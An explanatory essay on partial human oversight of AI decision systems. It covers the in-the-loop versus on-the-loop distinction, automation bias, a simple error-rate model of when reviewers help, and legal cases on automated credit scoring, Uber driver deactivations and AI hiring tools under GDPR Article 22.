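# Partial human oversight of AI decisions: advisory systems and supervised systems

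## Two kinds of partial human oversight

Under partial human oversight, an AI system does much of the work of making a decision, and a person keeps some power over the outcome. Engineers first dealt with this division of control in undersea vehicles, cockpits and power stations, and banks, hospitals, courts, carmakers and armies now deal with it too. Partial oversight takes two basic forms. An *advisory system* is an AI system whose output has no effect until a person acts on it or approves it. A *supervised system* acts by default while a person monitors it and can intervene.

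A woman applies for a loan of €8,000, and an AI system processes her income, debts and payment history and produces a refusal. At one bank, the refusal appears on a clerk's screen as a proposal, and she gets no answer until the clerk approves it. If the clerk goes home early on Friday, her file is still open on Monday. At another bank, the system sends the refusal at five o'clock unless the clerk stops it. If the clerk goes home early, the applicant still gets the refusal. The model, file, clerk and screen could be identical in both banks.

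*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the two kinds of oversight by the human's causal role. A human is *in the loop* of a decision process if and only if no run of the process can produce an effective decision without that human's contribution. A human is *on the loop* if every default run produces a decision without the human, but in some possible run the human steps in and prevents, changes or overrides the decision, or alters the process itself. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. The paper compares the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. To tell which role a clerk has, it is enough to know whether the process produces an effective decision when the clerk does nothing.

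Other writers use these terms differently, which causes a lot of confusion. Computer scientists often call someone who labels training examples a "human in the loop". *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, applies the phrase to everyone, including developers, whose role significantly affects decision quality at any stage of a system's life. This broad definition suits the study's aim of finding out who shapes loan decisions. But it gives the developer and the clerk the same name, which makes it harder to see what happens when an individual loan is decided.

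In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the loop metaphor altogether. They argue that it made sense in robotics, where signals run from sensors to a controller and commands run back to the motors, but that a loan decision has no such return path. They also object that the phrase "human in the loop" lets a vendor suggest safety without explaining what the human does. Their criticism of the metaphor is reasonable, but one of their design questions restates the causal test by asking whether the machine acts unless halted or needs a positive instruction.

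### Sign-offs, vetoes and three timings of control

In one system, a clerk must sign every refusal the AI produces. In another, the clerk has 24 hours to object before the refusal goes out. The two look alike to the clerk, who looks at a file in both cases, and the AI's result usually stands.

A system that requires human sign-off is still advisory. Baum and Laux hold that the sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become, because the output cannot take effect without it. A clerk who signs two hundred refusals an hour without reading them is therefore still in the loop. If refusals go out unless the clerk vetoes them within a set time, the clerk is supervising, even if he studies each file closely and lets every refusal pass. His attention is useful because he would have objected to a bad refusal, but it made no causal difference to the refusals that went out, since they would have gone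 out anyway.

A person's causal position in a decision therefore doesn't determine the quality of their oversight, and the careful clerk with the veto may protect applicants far better than the bored clerk with the stamp. *Effective oversight*, which the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, means oversight by someone prepared and able to notice errors and correct them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) measure it by whether harms from the system become less likely and less severe. They add that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to carry the action out.

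Baum and Laux define oversight as an on-the-loop role. They consider a clerk whose approval is necessary to be part of the system, able to oversee it only in a second role that conflicts with the first. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage. It is also a little hard to reconcile with the work of Gaube and colleagues, who include both Baum and Laux and whose example of real-time oversight is a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report. In many hospitals, such a report could not be issued without the radiologist's signature. The choice of definition matters little as long as one asks separately whether the human's act is necessary and whether the human is good at catching errors.

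On-the-loop control also varies in its timing. Baum and Laux distinguish three forms:

- *Real-time* control (they call it synchronous): the clerk watches refusals come up and can stop one before it goes out.
- *Delayed* control (asynchronous): the clerk reads last week's refusals on Monday, finds that the system has been misreading the income of self-employed people, and has the model corrected.
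- Control *set in advance* (anticipatory): before the system runs, the bank lays down that it may not refuse anyone with less than a year of credit history, and revises that limit as results come in.

Only real-time control can change the outcome of the case in hand. Control is real-time if the human can act before the output takes effect, however many hours pass. If the bank holds a day's refusals overnight so that the clerk can pull some out, that is still real-time control. (If the batch could not leave without the clerk's signature, the taxonomy's rule about sign-offs would make the system advisory.) Delayed control affects future decisions. The bank can also reopen last week's refusal, but the taxonomy has no separate category for that kind of repair. Such a repair matters to the applicant, though she may already have lost the flat she wanted the money for.

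Control set in advance is hard to distinguish from ordinary design, since every design choice limits what a system later does. Baum and Laux count it as oversight only if the limits concern a live process in a particular setting and people can revise them in light of how the system behaves.

One product can contain both arrangements, so the definitions always refer to a particular decision process, and calling the whole product "human in the loop" is uninformative at best. One example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to stop it. The car is advisory for lane changes and supervised for routing. The driver has no real-time control over emergency braking, though a setting for how readily the brakes engage would give the driver control in advance. A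 lender's system can likewise pay out small loans at once, subject to a clerk's veto, but hold every refusal until a clerk approves it.

### Ten levels of automation

The older way to describe partial oversight is a scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviews how people and computers might share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the scale in the form most people now cite and applied it separately to the stages of a task, from gathering information to carrying out an action. The right-hand column below is an addition to their scale.

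| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
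| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it determines that it should | The computer acts |
| 10 | Acts on its own and ignores the human | The computer acts |

Machine authority grows in even steps along the scale, but Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 also changes the kind of oversight. At level 5 the system acts only if the human approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action. Levels 2 to 5 are therefore advisory, and level 6 is supervision in real time. From level 7 upwards, the human learns of the action afterwards or perhaps never. Levels 7 to 9 allow only *after-the-fact review*, the checking of decisions that have already taken effect, and level 10 allows no review.

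The scale leaves out important details, such as how long a human has to veto a decision. Two seconds and two weeks both count as level 6. The scale also fits separate decisions better than continuous ones. When a car steers itself along a motorway, the driver has no set time to veto each small turn before it happens, but a driver with hands ready to take over is clearly supervising the car.

Designers have nonetheless drawn practical rules from the ten levels of automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration adopted the levels in its human-factors design standard, and its *Automation* (2003) recommends going no higher than level 4, where the system only suggests a preferred option, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Such a rule reflects the natural idea that when a mistake could be serious, nothing should happen until a person has agreed to it. Whether the rule works depends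 on what people do when a system recommends an answer.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The FAA standard divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone accepts the automated decision without cross-checking it or despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, where someone misses an anomaly because the automation did not flag it. For example, a clerk who approves a mistaken refusal makes an error of commission, while one who doesn't notice the refusal before it goes out makes an error of omission. According to the standard, early training may reduce commission errors among new users but is less likely to help with omissions or with the errors of experts.

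An experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured how often people adopt an AI model's suggestions, using 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Some participants saw the model's two candidate answers. Of these participants, 77% adopted the model's suggestion when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

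Long use of a system can erode a person's independence more subtly. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has been shaped over months by the warning system's predictions. Even when the clinician overrides the system, that judgment comes partly from the system. Similarly, a loan clerk who has learned from a model which borrowers look risky will tend to miss the same things as the model.

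### When checking reduces errors

It is tempting to think that a second look can only help. A small model shows why it may not. Suppose the AI errs in a share *p* of cases. The human corrects a share *c* of those errors, and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the AI's correct outputs. The errors that survive are *p*(1 − *c*). The new ones that the human introduces are (1 − *p*)*f*. So the final error rate is

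*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

and this is lower than *p*, the error rate of the AI alone, only if

*pc* > (1 − *p*)*f*.

Human oversight reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. This is harder when the AI is good, because most of its outputs are already correct and reviewers may wrongly change them.

If an AI decides 10,000 loan applications and errs in 5% of them, it makes 500 wrong decisions and 9,500 right ones. A clerk who corrects half the errors (*c* = 50%) removes 250. To do more good than harm, the clerk must overturn fewer than 250 of the right decisions, so *f*, the share of right decisions overturned, must stay below about 2.6%. If the AI improves and errs in only 1% of cases, the same clerk removes 50 of 100 errors, and *f* must stay below about 0.5%.

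Suppose *f* is 1%, which seems low enough for a careful clerk. The clerk reduces the weaker AI's error rate from 5% to 3.45% but, without behaving any differently, raises the better AI's from 1% to 1.49%. For every 50 correct overrides of the better AI, the clerk makes 99 wrong ones. The better AI with the clerk still makes fewer errors than the weaker AI with the clerk, so this is not a reason for the bank to keep the weaker one. The FAA standard makes the same point about alarms, noting that even a very sensitive warning system will give many false alarms when the event is rare.

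Equivalently, *c*/*f* must exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, the human must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one; if it errs in 1%, more than 99 times. In the experiment with the 122 questions, participants rejected wrong suggestions 39% of the time and right ones 23% of the time, a ratio of about 1.7. Even if every rejection of a wrong suggestion had led to the right answer, people with those rates would improve only an AI that errs in more than about 37% of cases. The questions were hard, chosen because the model was unsure. A loan officer with a file and ten years' experience ought to do better, but 1.7 is far below the 19 needed when the AI errs in 5% of cases.

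Wider evidence supports this. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI outperformed the humans and improved it where the AI did not.

Human oversight also improved results in a field experiment on lending, which Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Loan evaluators worked with an algorithm that was already highly accurate, and the team outperformed either side alone because the evaluators made a small number of well-chosen corrections. They did best when they overrode the algorithm because its stated reasons contradicted one another. Showing them those reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but their disagreements were more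 often correct. In the model's terms, *c* went up and *f* went down. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse, as the inequality would suggest.

### Late interventions and changing rates

So far the clerk has had unlimited time, as in an advisory system, where the file waits until the clerk decides. In a supervised system time is limited, and an error that the clerk recognises ten minutes after the letter has gone out stays uncorrected for that applicant. So *c* is the share of errors the supervisor recognises multiplied by the share of those that the supervisor reaches in time.

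If the clerk who recognises half of the errors makes only 40% of those recognitions before five o'clock, *c* drops from 50% to 20%. With the AI that errs in 5% of cases and *f* still at 1%, the final error rate is 4.95%, so the bank is paying for almost no improvement. Lateness might also block mistaken overrides. If it blocks them in the same proportion, *f* falls to 0.4% and the final rate is 4.38%, still well above the 3.45% that the same clerk achieves when the file waits. Which is more realistic probably depends on the work. Clerks quickly override a file that merely looks odd, while a real error often takes some investigation to find, and in that case lateness will reduce *c* proportionally more than *f*.

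Delayed control and control set in advance affect *p*, not *c*, because they change the system or the limits within which it runs. This can have the larger effect, because a review that finds one systematic fault may prevent more errors than a clerk could catch in a year.

The model rests on assumptions that do not always hold in practice. It allows only two possible outcomes, so anyone who overrides a wrong answer automatically gets the right one. In the experiment with the 122 questions, only 28.9% of those who rejected a wrong suggestion got the answer right. The model also requires that a right answer exists, but a credit decision can meet some criteria for a good decision and fail others. Züger and colleagues describe a good credit decision as one that is at least profitable, carries a low risk of default and complies with the law, and one could reasonably also require it to be free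 from discrimination.

The formula also counts all errors as equal. Lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid are one error each, though the first harms the bank and the second harms the applicant. In Lu's experiment, the team wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers without a significant rise in risky approvals. An overall error rate would miss part of that result's value because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

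*c* and *f* vary, and treating them as fixed is the assumption most likely to mislead. They change over a shift, because attention declines as monitoring goes on, and they change with the AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. A more accurate AI can therefore be harder to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose research Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises, find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, because reviewers are spending effort on outputs that are almost always correct. An organisation may then rationally choose to do without the human, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people attentive. If *c* falls from 50% to 20% as *p* falls from 5% to 1%, the permitted *f* is 0.2%, or about one spoiled decision in 500, instead of the 0.5% it would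 be if *c* had stayed at 50%.

Higher volume makes things worse still, because the model gives an error rate, but the harm to people depends on the number of errors. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency where AI-assisted development triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

As a solution, Wharton recommends an AI whose weak spots are predictable, so that people know where to look. The model supports this. If 80 of the better AI's 100 errors in 10,000 applications fall within an identifiable group of 500, such as applicants with irregular income, then *p* within that group is 16%, and a clerk who corrects half the errors there reduces the total as long as *f* is below about 9.5%. If the clerk checks only those 500 files, with *f* at 1% as before, the total falls from 100 errors to about 64, whereas checking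 all 10,000 would raise it to 149.

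## Credit scores that count as decisions

A clerk who reviews a loan refusal can correct only the errors they can see. Many lenders buy part of the assessment from a credit agency, which collects payment records and produces a score for each applicant. The clerk sees this score, but the people who know how it was calculated work for the agency and have no say over the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German agency involved.

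A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% (Nathan Genicot, *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023) and described its method in broad terms. SCHUFA places each person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group has behaved. It refused to disclose the factors in the score or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

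OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that it could.

SCHUFA's account of its role was accurate in the sense that a score has no effect until a lender acts on it. By Baum and Laux's causal test, SCHUFA therefore runs an advisory system. The Court nevertheless held that such a system can legally count as the decision-maker if the lender relies on it heavily enough.

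### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The word "right" might suggest that someone has to object first. The Court of Justice read the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. Three conditions must all hold:

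- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how reliably they will pay.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

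Human involvement has to be meaningful to count, so a decision still meets the second condition if a clerk merely passes on the result.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Court held that a national law authorising such decisions must provide at least the same safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

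An online lender that uses the contract exception can therefore send refusals at once and have a human review only those that applicants contest. This after-the-fact review depends on applicants knowing enough to contest a refusal, so the GDPR also gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision. OQ wanted this kind of information, but SCHUFA owed it to her only if it had itself taken a decision.

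### Why the Court treated the score as a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice interpreted the word broadly enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation, noting that a decision "may include a measure" under the regulation's preamble. SCHUFA's scoring easily met the second condition because it is automated profiling.

The remaining question was how the score affected the applicant. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, regardless of who issues the refusal. As Genicot observes, the Court considered whether the score determined the outcome when it assessed effects, though the question seems to belong to the definition of a decision. In practice, almost any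 score can therefore meet the first condition, and the dispute is then about how lenders use it.

The finding about refusals is weak evidence of how banks in general behave. The judgment gives no refusal rate and no sample of lenders, and the Wiesbaden court's question already assumed that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court settled the legal consequences if a lender relies on a score that much, but whether a particular lender does so has to be established with evidence in each case.

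The Court also argued that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain it but would be unable to, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores. Two companies could therefore avoid the duty to explain by dividing the work between them.

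This argument is persuasive, but it supports a broader rule than the one the Court adopted. An applicant faces the same gap if the bank treats the score as one factor among ten. She still can't find out from the bank how the agency produced the number, and if the score wasn't decisive, Article 22 doesn't require the agency to tell her.

Because the score counts as a decision, it is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. A German law on scoring was the obvious candidate, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it because the law regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the law qualifies, but warned that a national law cannot authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's other rules.

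### Lenders that follow the score less often

The judgment describes the necessary reliance in three ways: the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score plays "a determining role", and a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". It gives no percentage, and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions would not by itself show reliance. Suppose that 10% of applicants have low scores, and that a lender who has never seen the scores refuses 10% of applicants for unrelated reasons. The lender's decisions will still match the scores for 82% of applicants: 81% have good scores and get loans, and 1% have low scores and are refused.

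The more useful figure is the share of low-scoring applicants whom the lender refuses, which underlies the Wiesbaden finding.

If it refuses 990 of them, or 99%, the case looks like SCHUFA. The lender could reply that its clerks study every file and nearly always agree with the score because it is very accurate. The refusal rate alone cannot disprove this, so a court would have to look at how long the clerks spend on a file, what they see besides the score, and how often they ask an applicant for more documents. Because people readily accept automated suggestions, the lender should have to produce that evidence.

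If the lender refuses 80% of 1,000 low-scoring applicants, it lends to 200, and "almost all" no longer fits. Whether the ruling applies probably depends on how those 200 got their loans. It is more likely to apply if a bank rule exempts customers whose salary goes into an account there, because the score alone decided the other 800 cases. It is less likely to apply if clerks read all 1,000 files and found good reasons to lend to 200 people, because they also considered the 800 they refused, and the score had a smaller role.

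A refusal rate of 50% can seem to fall outside the ruling because it averages two different processes. The bank might automatically refuse all 500 low-scoring people who apply online for small loans, and grant loans to all 500 who apply at a branch, after an interview. The refusal rate for online applicants is then 100%. Reliance on a score therefore has to be measured separately for each decision process, as does the human's role in it.

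If clerks instead weigh each of the 1,000 low-scoring applicants' files and refuse half, the score is probably not determining, but it may still matter a great deal. If the same clerks refuse only 5% of applicants with good scores, low-scoring applicants are ten times as likely to be refused. Some of that difference will reflect other facts in their files, such as low income, but these applicants still have an obvious interest in knowing how the agency calculated the score. On the most natural reading of the judgment, Article 22 gives them no right to that information.

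A fourth lender refuses everyone with a low score and has clerks examine everyone else, so a good score does not guarantee a loan. The finding in SCHUFA concerned only what happens after a low score, so it covers this lender, even though the lender might describe the score as a first filter that leaves the real decisions to people. An applicant below the cutoff never reaches a clerk, so the agency has made the decision about that applicant. If a clerk refuses an applicant with a good score, the score was not decisive and the agency has only supplied information, even though the bank and the formula are the same.

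### What the agency can know about its customers

A credit agency can fairly object that its legal position now depends on other companies' conduct. Genicot points out that the same score can count as a decision when a bank relies on it alone, but not when a bank weighs it with other factors. The agency has to tell people about automated decision-making before it processes their data, when it may not know which kind of bank will ask for the score. Insurers and employers also use credit scores and may give them different weight.

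One reply is that the agency sells its scores under contract, so it can ask lenders how they use the scores and forbid them to refuse anyone on the score alone. This would help, but an agency has limited means of checking what its customers do, and a lender that breaks such a term has a strong incentive to hide it.

Genicot raises the possibility of treating every credit agency score as a decision, however lenders use it, and suggests drawing on the US Fair Credit Reporting Act. Under that act, agencies must disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee and describe the key factors that lowered them. These duties apply whatever the score is later used for, so the agency doesn't have to guess how lenders will use it. In the EU, however, calling every score a decision would also bring them all under the prohibition, even those that lenders barely look at. A separate duty to explain any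 credit score would close the gap that worried the Court without that side effect.

The objection is weaker against the duty to explain than against the prohibition. An agency may not know how a lender will use a score, but it always knows how it calculated the score, and it is usually the only party that does.

### What counts as an explanation

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice returned to what that duty requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how the agency had reached its result, but the agency relied on trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had.

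The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell OQ that without one disputed unpaid bill her score would have been 93% instead of 85.96%. (The bill and the 93% are invented.) She could then check whether the bill was hers.

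A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The company can therefore no longer decide for itself how much the applicant may learn. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Even a good explanation of the score does not fully explain the refusal, because a score of 85.96% leads to a refusal only if the lender has chosen a cutoff above it. An employee of the agency can correct a false entry and recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan, and the bank's clerk, who can grant it, may not know whether the score is sound. An applicant who wants a real second look may therefore have to persuade the agency first and then apply to the bank again.

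### The attempt to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its reasoning appears in recital 38 of the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The Commission wanted to make clear that solely automated decisions are allowed when certain conditions are met, and that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

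The point about necessity would have made the larger practical difference. A lender that relies on the contract exception today faces the argument that automation is hardly necessary, since clerks decided on loans for generations. Under the Commission's version, this argument would have failed, and lenders could more easily have decided without a human. Applicants could still have asked for one afterwards.

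The Council, which represents the member states, did not accept this. The compromise text of February 2026 deleted both the amendment and the recital, leaving Article 22 as it was, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (EDRi, 2026), an analysis by a digital rights network that opposed the change. The member states agreed their full negotiating position on 21 October. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) lists the position's main changes to the GDPR, which concern matters such as pseudonymised data, biometric verification and AI training. The list does not include Article 22.

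The European Parliament has not yet agreed on a position. In June, a joint draft report by two of its committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament should reach a common position in February 2027 and can then negotiate with the Council. Until those negotiations end, the current Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply, though the Commission's version could in principle return.

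### Colorado's "substantial factor" test

Colorado's legislature chose a much lower threshold in its 2024 act on artificial intelligence. The act covered AI systems that make a "consequential decision", such as one about a loan, a job or a home, or that are a "substantial factor" in making it. An AI output counted as a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the outcome. A prediction or recommendation about a consumer also counted if someone used it as a basis for the decision.

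In August 2025, legislators postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026. The 2024 wording is not a reliable guide to current Colorado law, but it is a useful contrast to the SCHUFA standard.

The act would have covered all four lenders, leaving aside its special provisions for regulated banks. The clerks who refuse half of their low-scoring applicants use the score as a basis for their decisions, and it can change the outcome in a close case. Nobody would have needed to establish how often the lender followed the score. The test would not have covered a score that arrived after the decision or that the clerk never opened.

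A threshold this low covers a great many ordinary tools, but Colorado could set it there because the law still allowed those tools to be used. Developers and users of a covered system had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Consumers who received an adverse decision had the right to learn the main reasons, including how the AI had contributed, to correct wrong data, and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Under Article 22, by contrast, a score that crosses the threshold is prohibited unless an exception applies.

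## When a human review counts in driver deactivations and hiring

A company can stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a person makes the decision and their involvement is meaningful. Uber argued that it had met this condition when it closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether its staff had been meaningfully involved. The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber for other deactivations that it found had involved no human.

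### How Uber deactivated drivers

Uber drivers get their rides through an app, so a driver whose account Uber deactivates can't earn money there. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters, August 2026) that Uber temporarily suspended some drivers when its systems concluded that they had taken detours to inflate fares or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Drivers with low customer ratings could also lose their accounts, sometimes permanently.

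Uber described a two-stage process for permanently closing an account over fraud. Software called ERAF first applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious activity, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case. Two employees from Uber's operational risk team then investigated. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's signal, and both had to agree before Uber closed the account.

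Under Baum and Laux's causal test, Uber's automatic suspensions come from a supervised system, while the process Uber described for permanent closures is advisory. The difference may mean little to a driver whose account is blocked during the investigation, because the driver can't earn money from Uber while waiting for the two employees to act.

### Two courts and the same two reviewers

Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for fraud sued the company in Amsterdam. The dispute was mostly about whether the decisions were "solely" automated (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The district court accepted in 2021 that they were not. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court relied on Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each signal and that two of its members had to agree.

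On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal came to the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers before it. Uber described the procedure in much the same way, but the court wanted to know what the reviewers had done in these cases. Uber did not explain how they had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, adds that Uber had not shown the work of its risk team in Kraków to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber also gave no examples or numbers of drivers whose cases the team had decided on the basis of a conversation with them after a first warning and a temporary block.

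The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court thought the interview made it plausible enough that a human had really intervened.

An interview can bring out facts that the software doesn't have. A detour that looks like fraud in the trip data may have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road, and the driver is the person most likely to know it. An interview also leaves a record that the company can show a court. But a good review doesn't always require an interview, because an employee could clear a driver by checking the route against a list of road closures. An interview also doesn't guarantee a good review, since an employee who has already made up their mind may learn nothing from it.

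The ruling is therefore best read as one about proof. The court held that Uber, which had the records, had failed to show that the Kraków team's work made a difference, but it did not establish that the team never read the files. Putting the burden of proof on Uber is sensible, since a driver cannot find out what happened in an office in another country.

The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified telling the three drivers nothing about how the automated decisions worked. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

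### The fine of €824.99 million

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), investigated a wider set of deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began in France, where a human rights group complained to the national regulator on behalf of 171 drivers. It then went to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026 the AP announced a fine of €824,990,000.

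According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the AP found that Uber automatically deactivated accounts temporarily if it suspected fraud or customer ratings were too low, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. CNIL, the French regulator, attributes the finding on deactivations to "the complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The AP therefore did not have to judge, as the Court of Appeal had, how carefully anyone had reviewed these cases.

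Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation decisions, that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, and that people reviewed those cases before any permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021, it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. That figure covers only one of the five years and excludes drivers Uber temporarily suspended over suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people lost income. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), the fine is 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, less than half the GDPR's 4% ceiling.

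Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 there was no final court decision. The AP says that Uber has stopped the violations.

If Uber can show on appeal that employees looked at the permanent deactivations for low ratings, the court will probably have to ask what those employees did, as the Court of Appeal did in 2023. Uber defends the temporary suspensions differently, mainly by arguing that they were short and that drivers could dispute them. A platform has a good reason to suspend first and investigate later, because a driver who is cheating passengers would otherwise continue during the investigation. Article 22's contract exception might allow this if the platform can show that automatic suspension is necessary and lets drivers contest it with a human reviewer. But drivers can hardly contest an automated decision if they don't know that software made it, so the AP's finding about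 information matters here too.

### Red, amber and green applicants

Uber's drivers noticed when their accounts stopped working, but a rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether anyone read the application. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked employers how they used automated recruitment tools and published its findings in March 2026.

Many of these tools give each candidate a "fit" score based on written applications and skills tests. Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores on a dashboard and manually select candidates for the next stage, so most regarded their tools as decision support. However, the ICO concludes from the evidence in its chapter *Meaningful human involvement* that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. It often saw signs that managers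 were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

The ICO illustrates this with a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores. Because there are many applications, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time.

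Some invented numbers show how much of a hiring round this can cover. Suppose 1,000 people apply and a proper reading takes five minutes.

| Score | Applicants | What the manager does | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 150 | Reads every application | 12 hours 30 minutes |
| Amber | 250 | Reads 100 and rejects the other 150 unopened | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Red | 600 | Glances at each for five seconds, then rejects | 50 minutes |

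The manager has worked hard, spending nearly 22 hours on the applications, more than half a working week, but only 250 people got a real review. The other 750 were rejected on their scores, if we count the unopened amber applications with the red ones. Reading every application would have taken more than 83 hours.

The manager also focuses on the wrong applications for catching unfair rejections. If 30 of the 600 red candidates are strong, the manager will find almost none of them, and nothing in the process will reveal the mistake, because nobody interviews or hires these people. A mistaken green score is much easier to discover because the manager reads the application and may later meet the candidate.

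The causal and legal tests give different results in this example. The tool is advisory because no red candidate is rejected until the manager clicks, but in law the rejection is still solely automated. Conversely, a manager who has only a veto, but reads every application in time to use it, has the kind of real influence that the ICO looks for.

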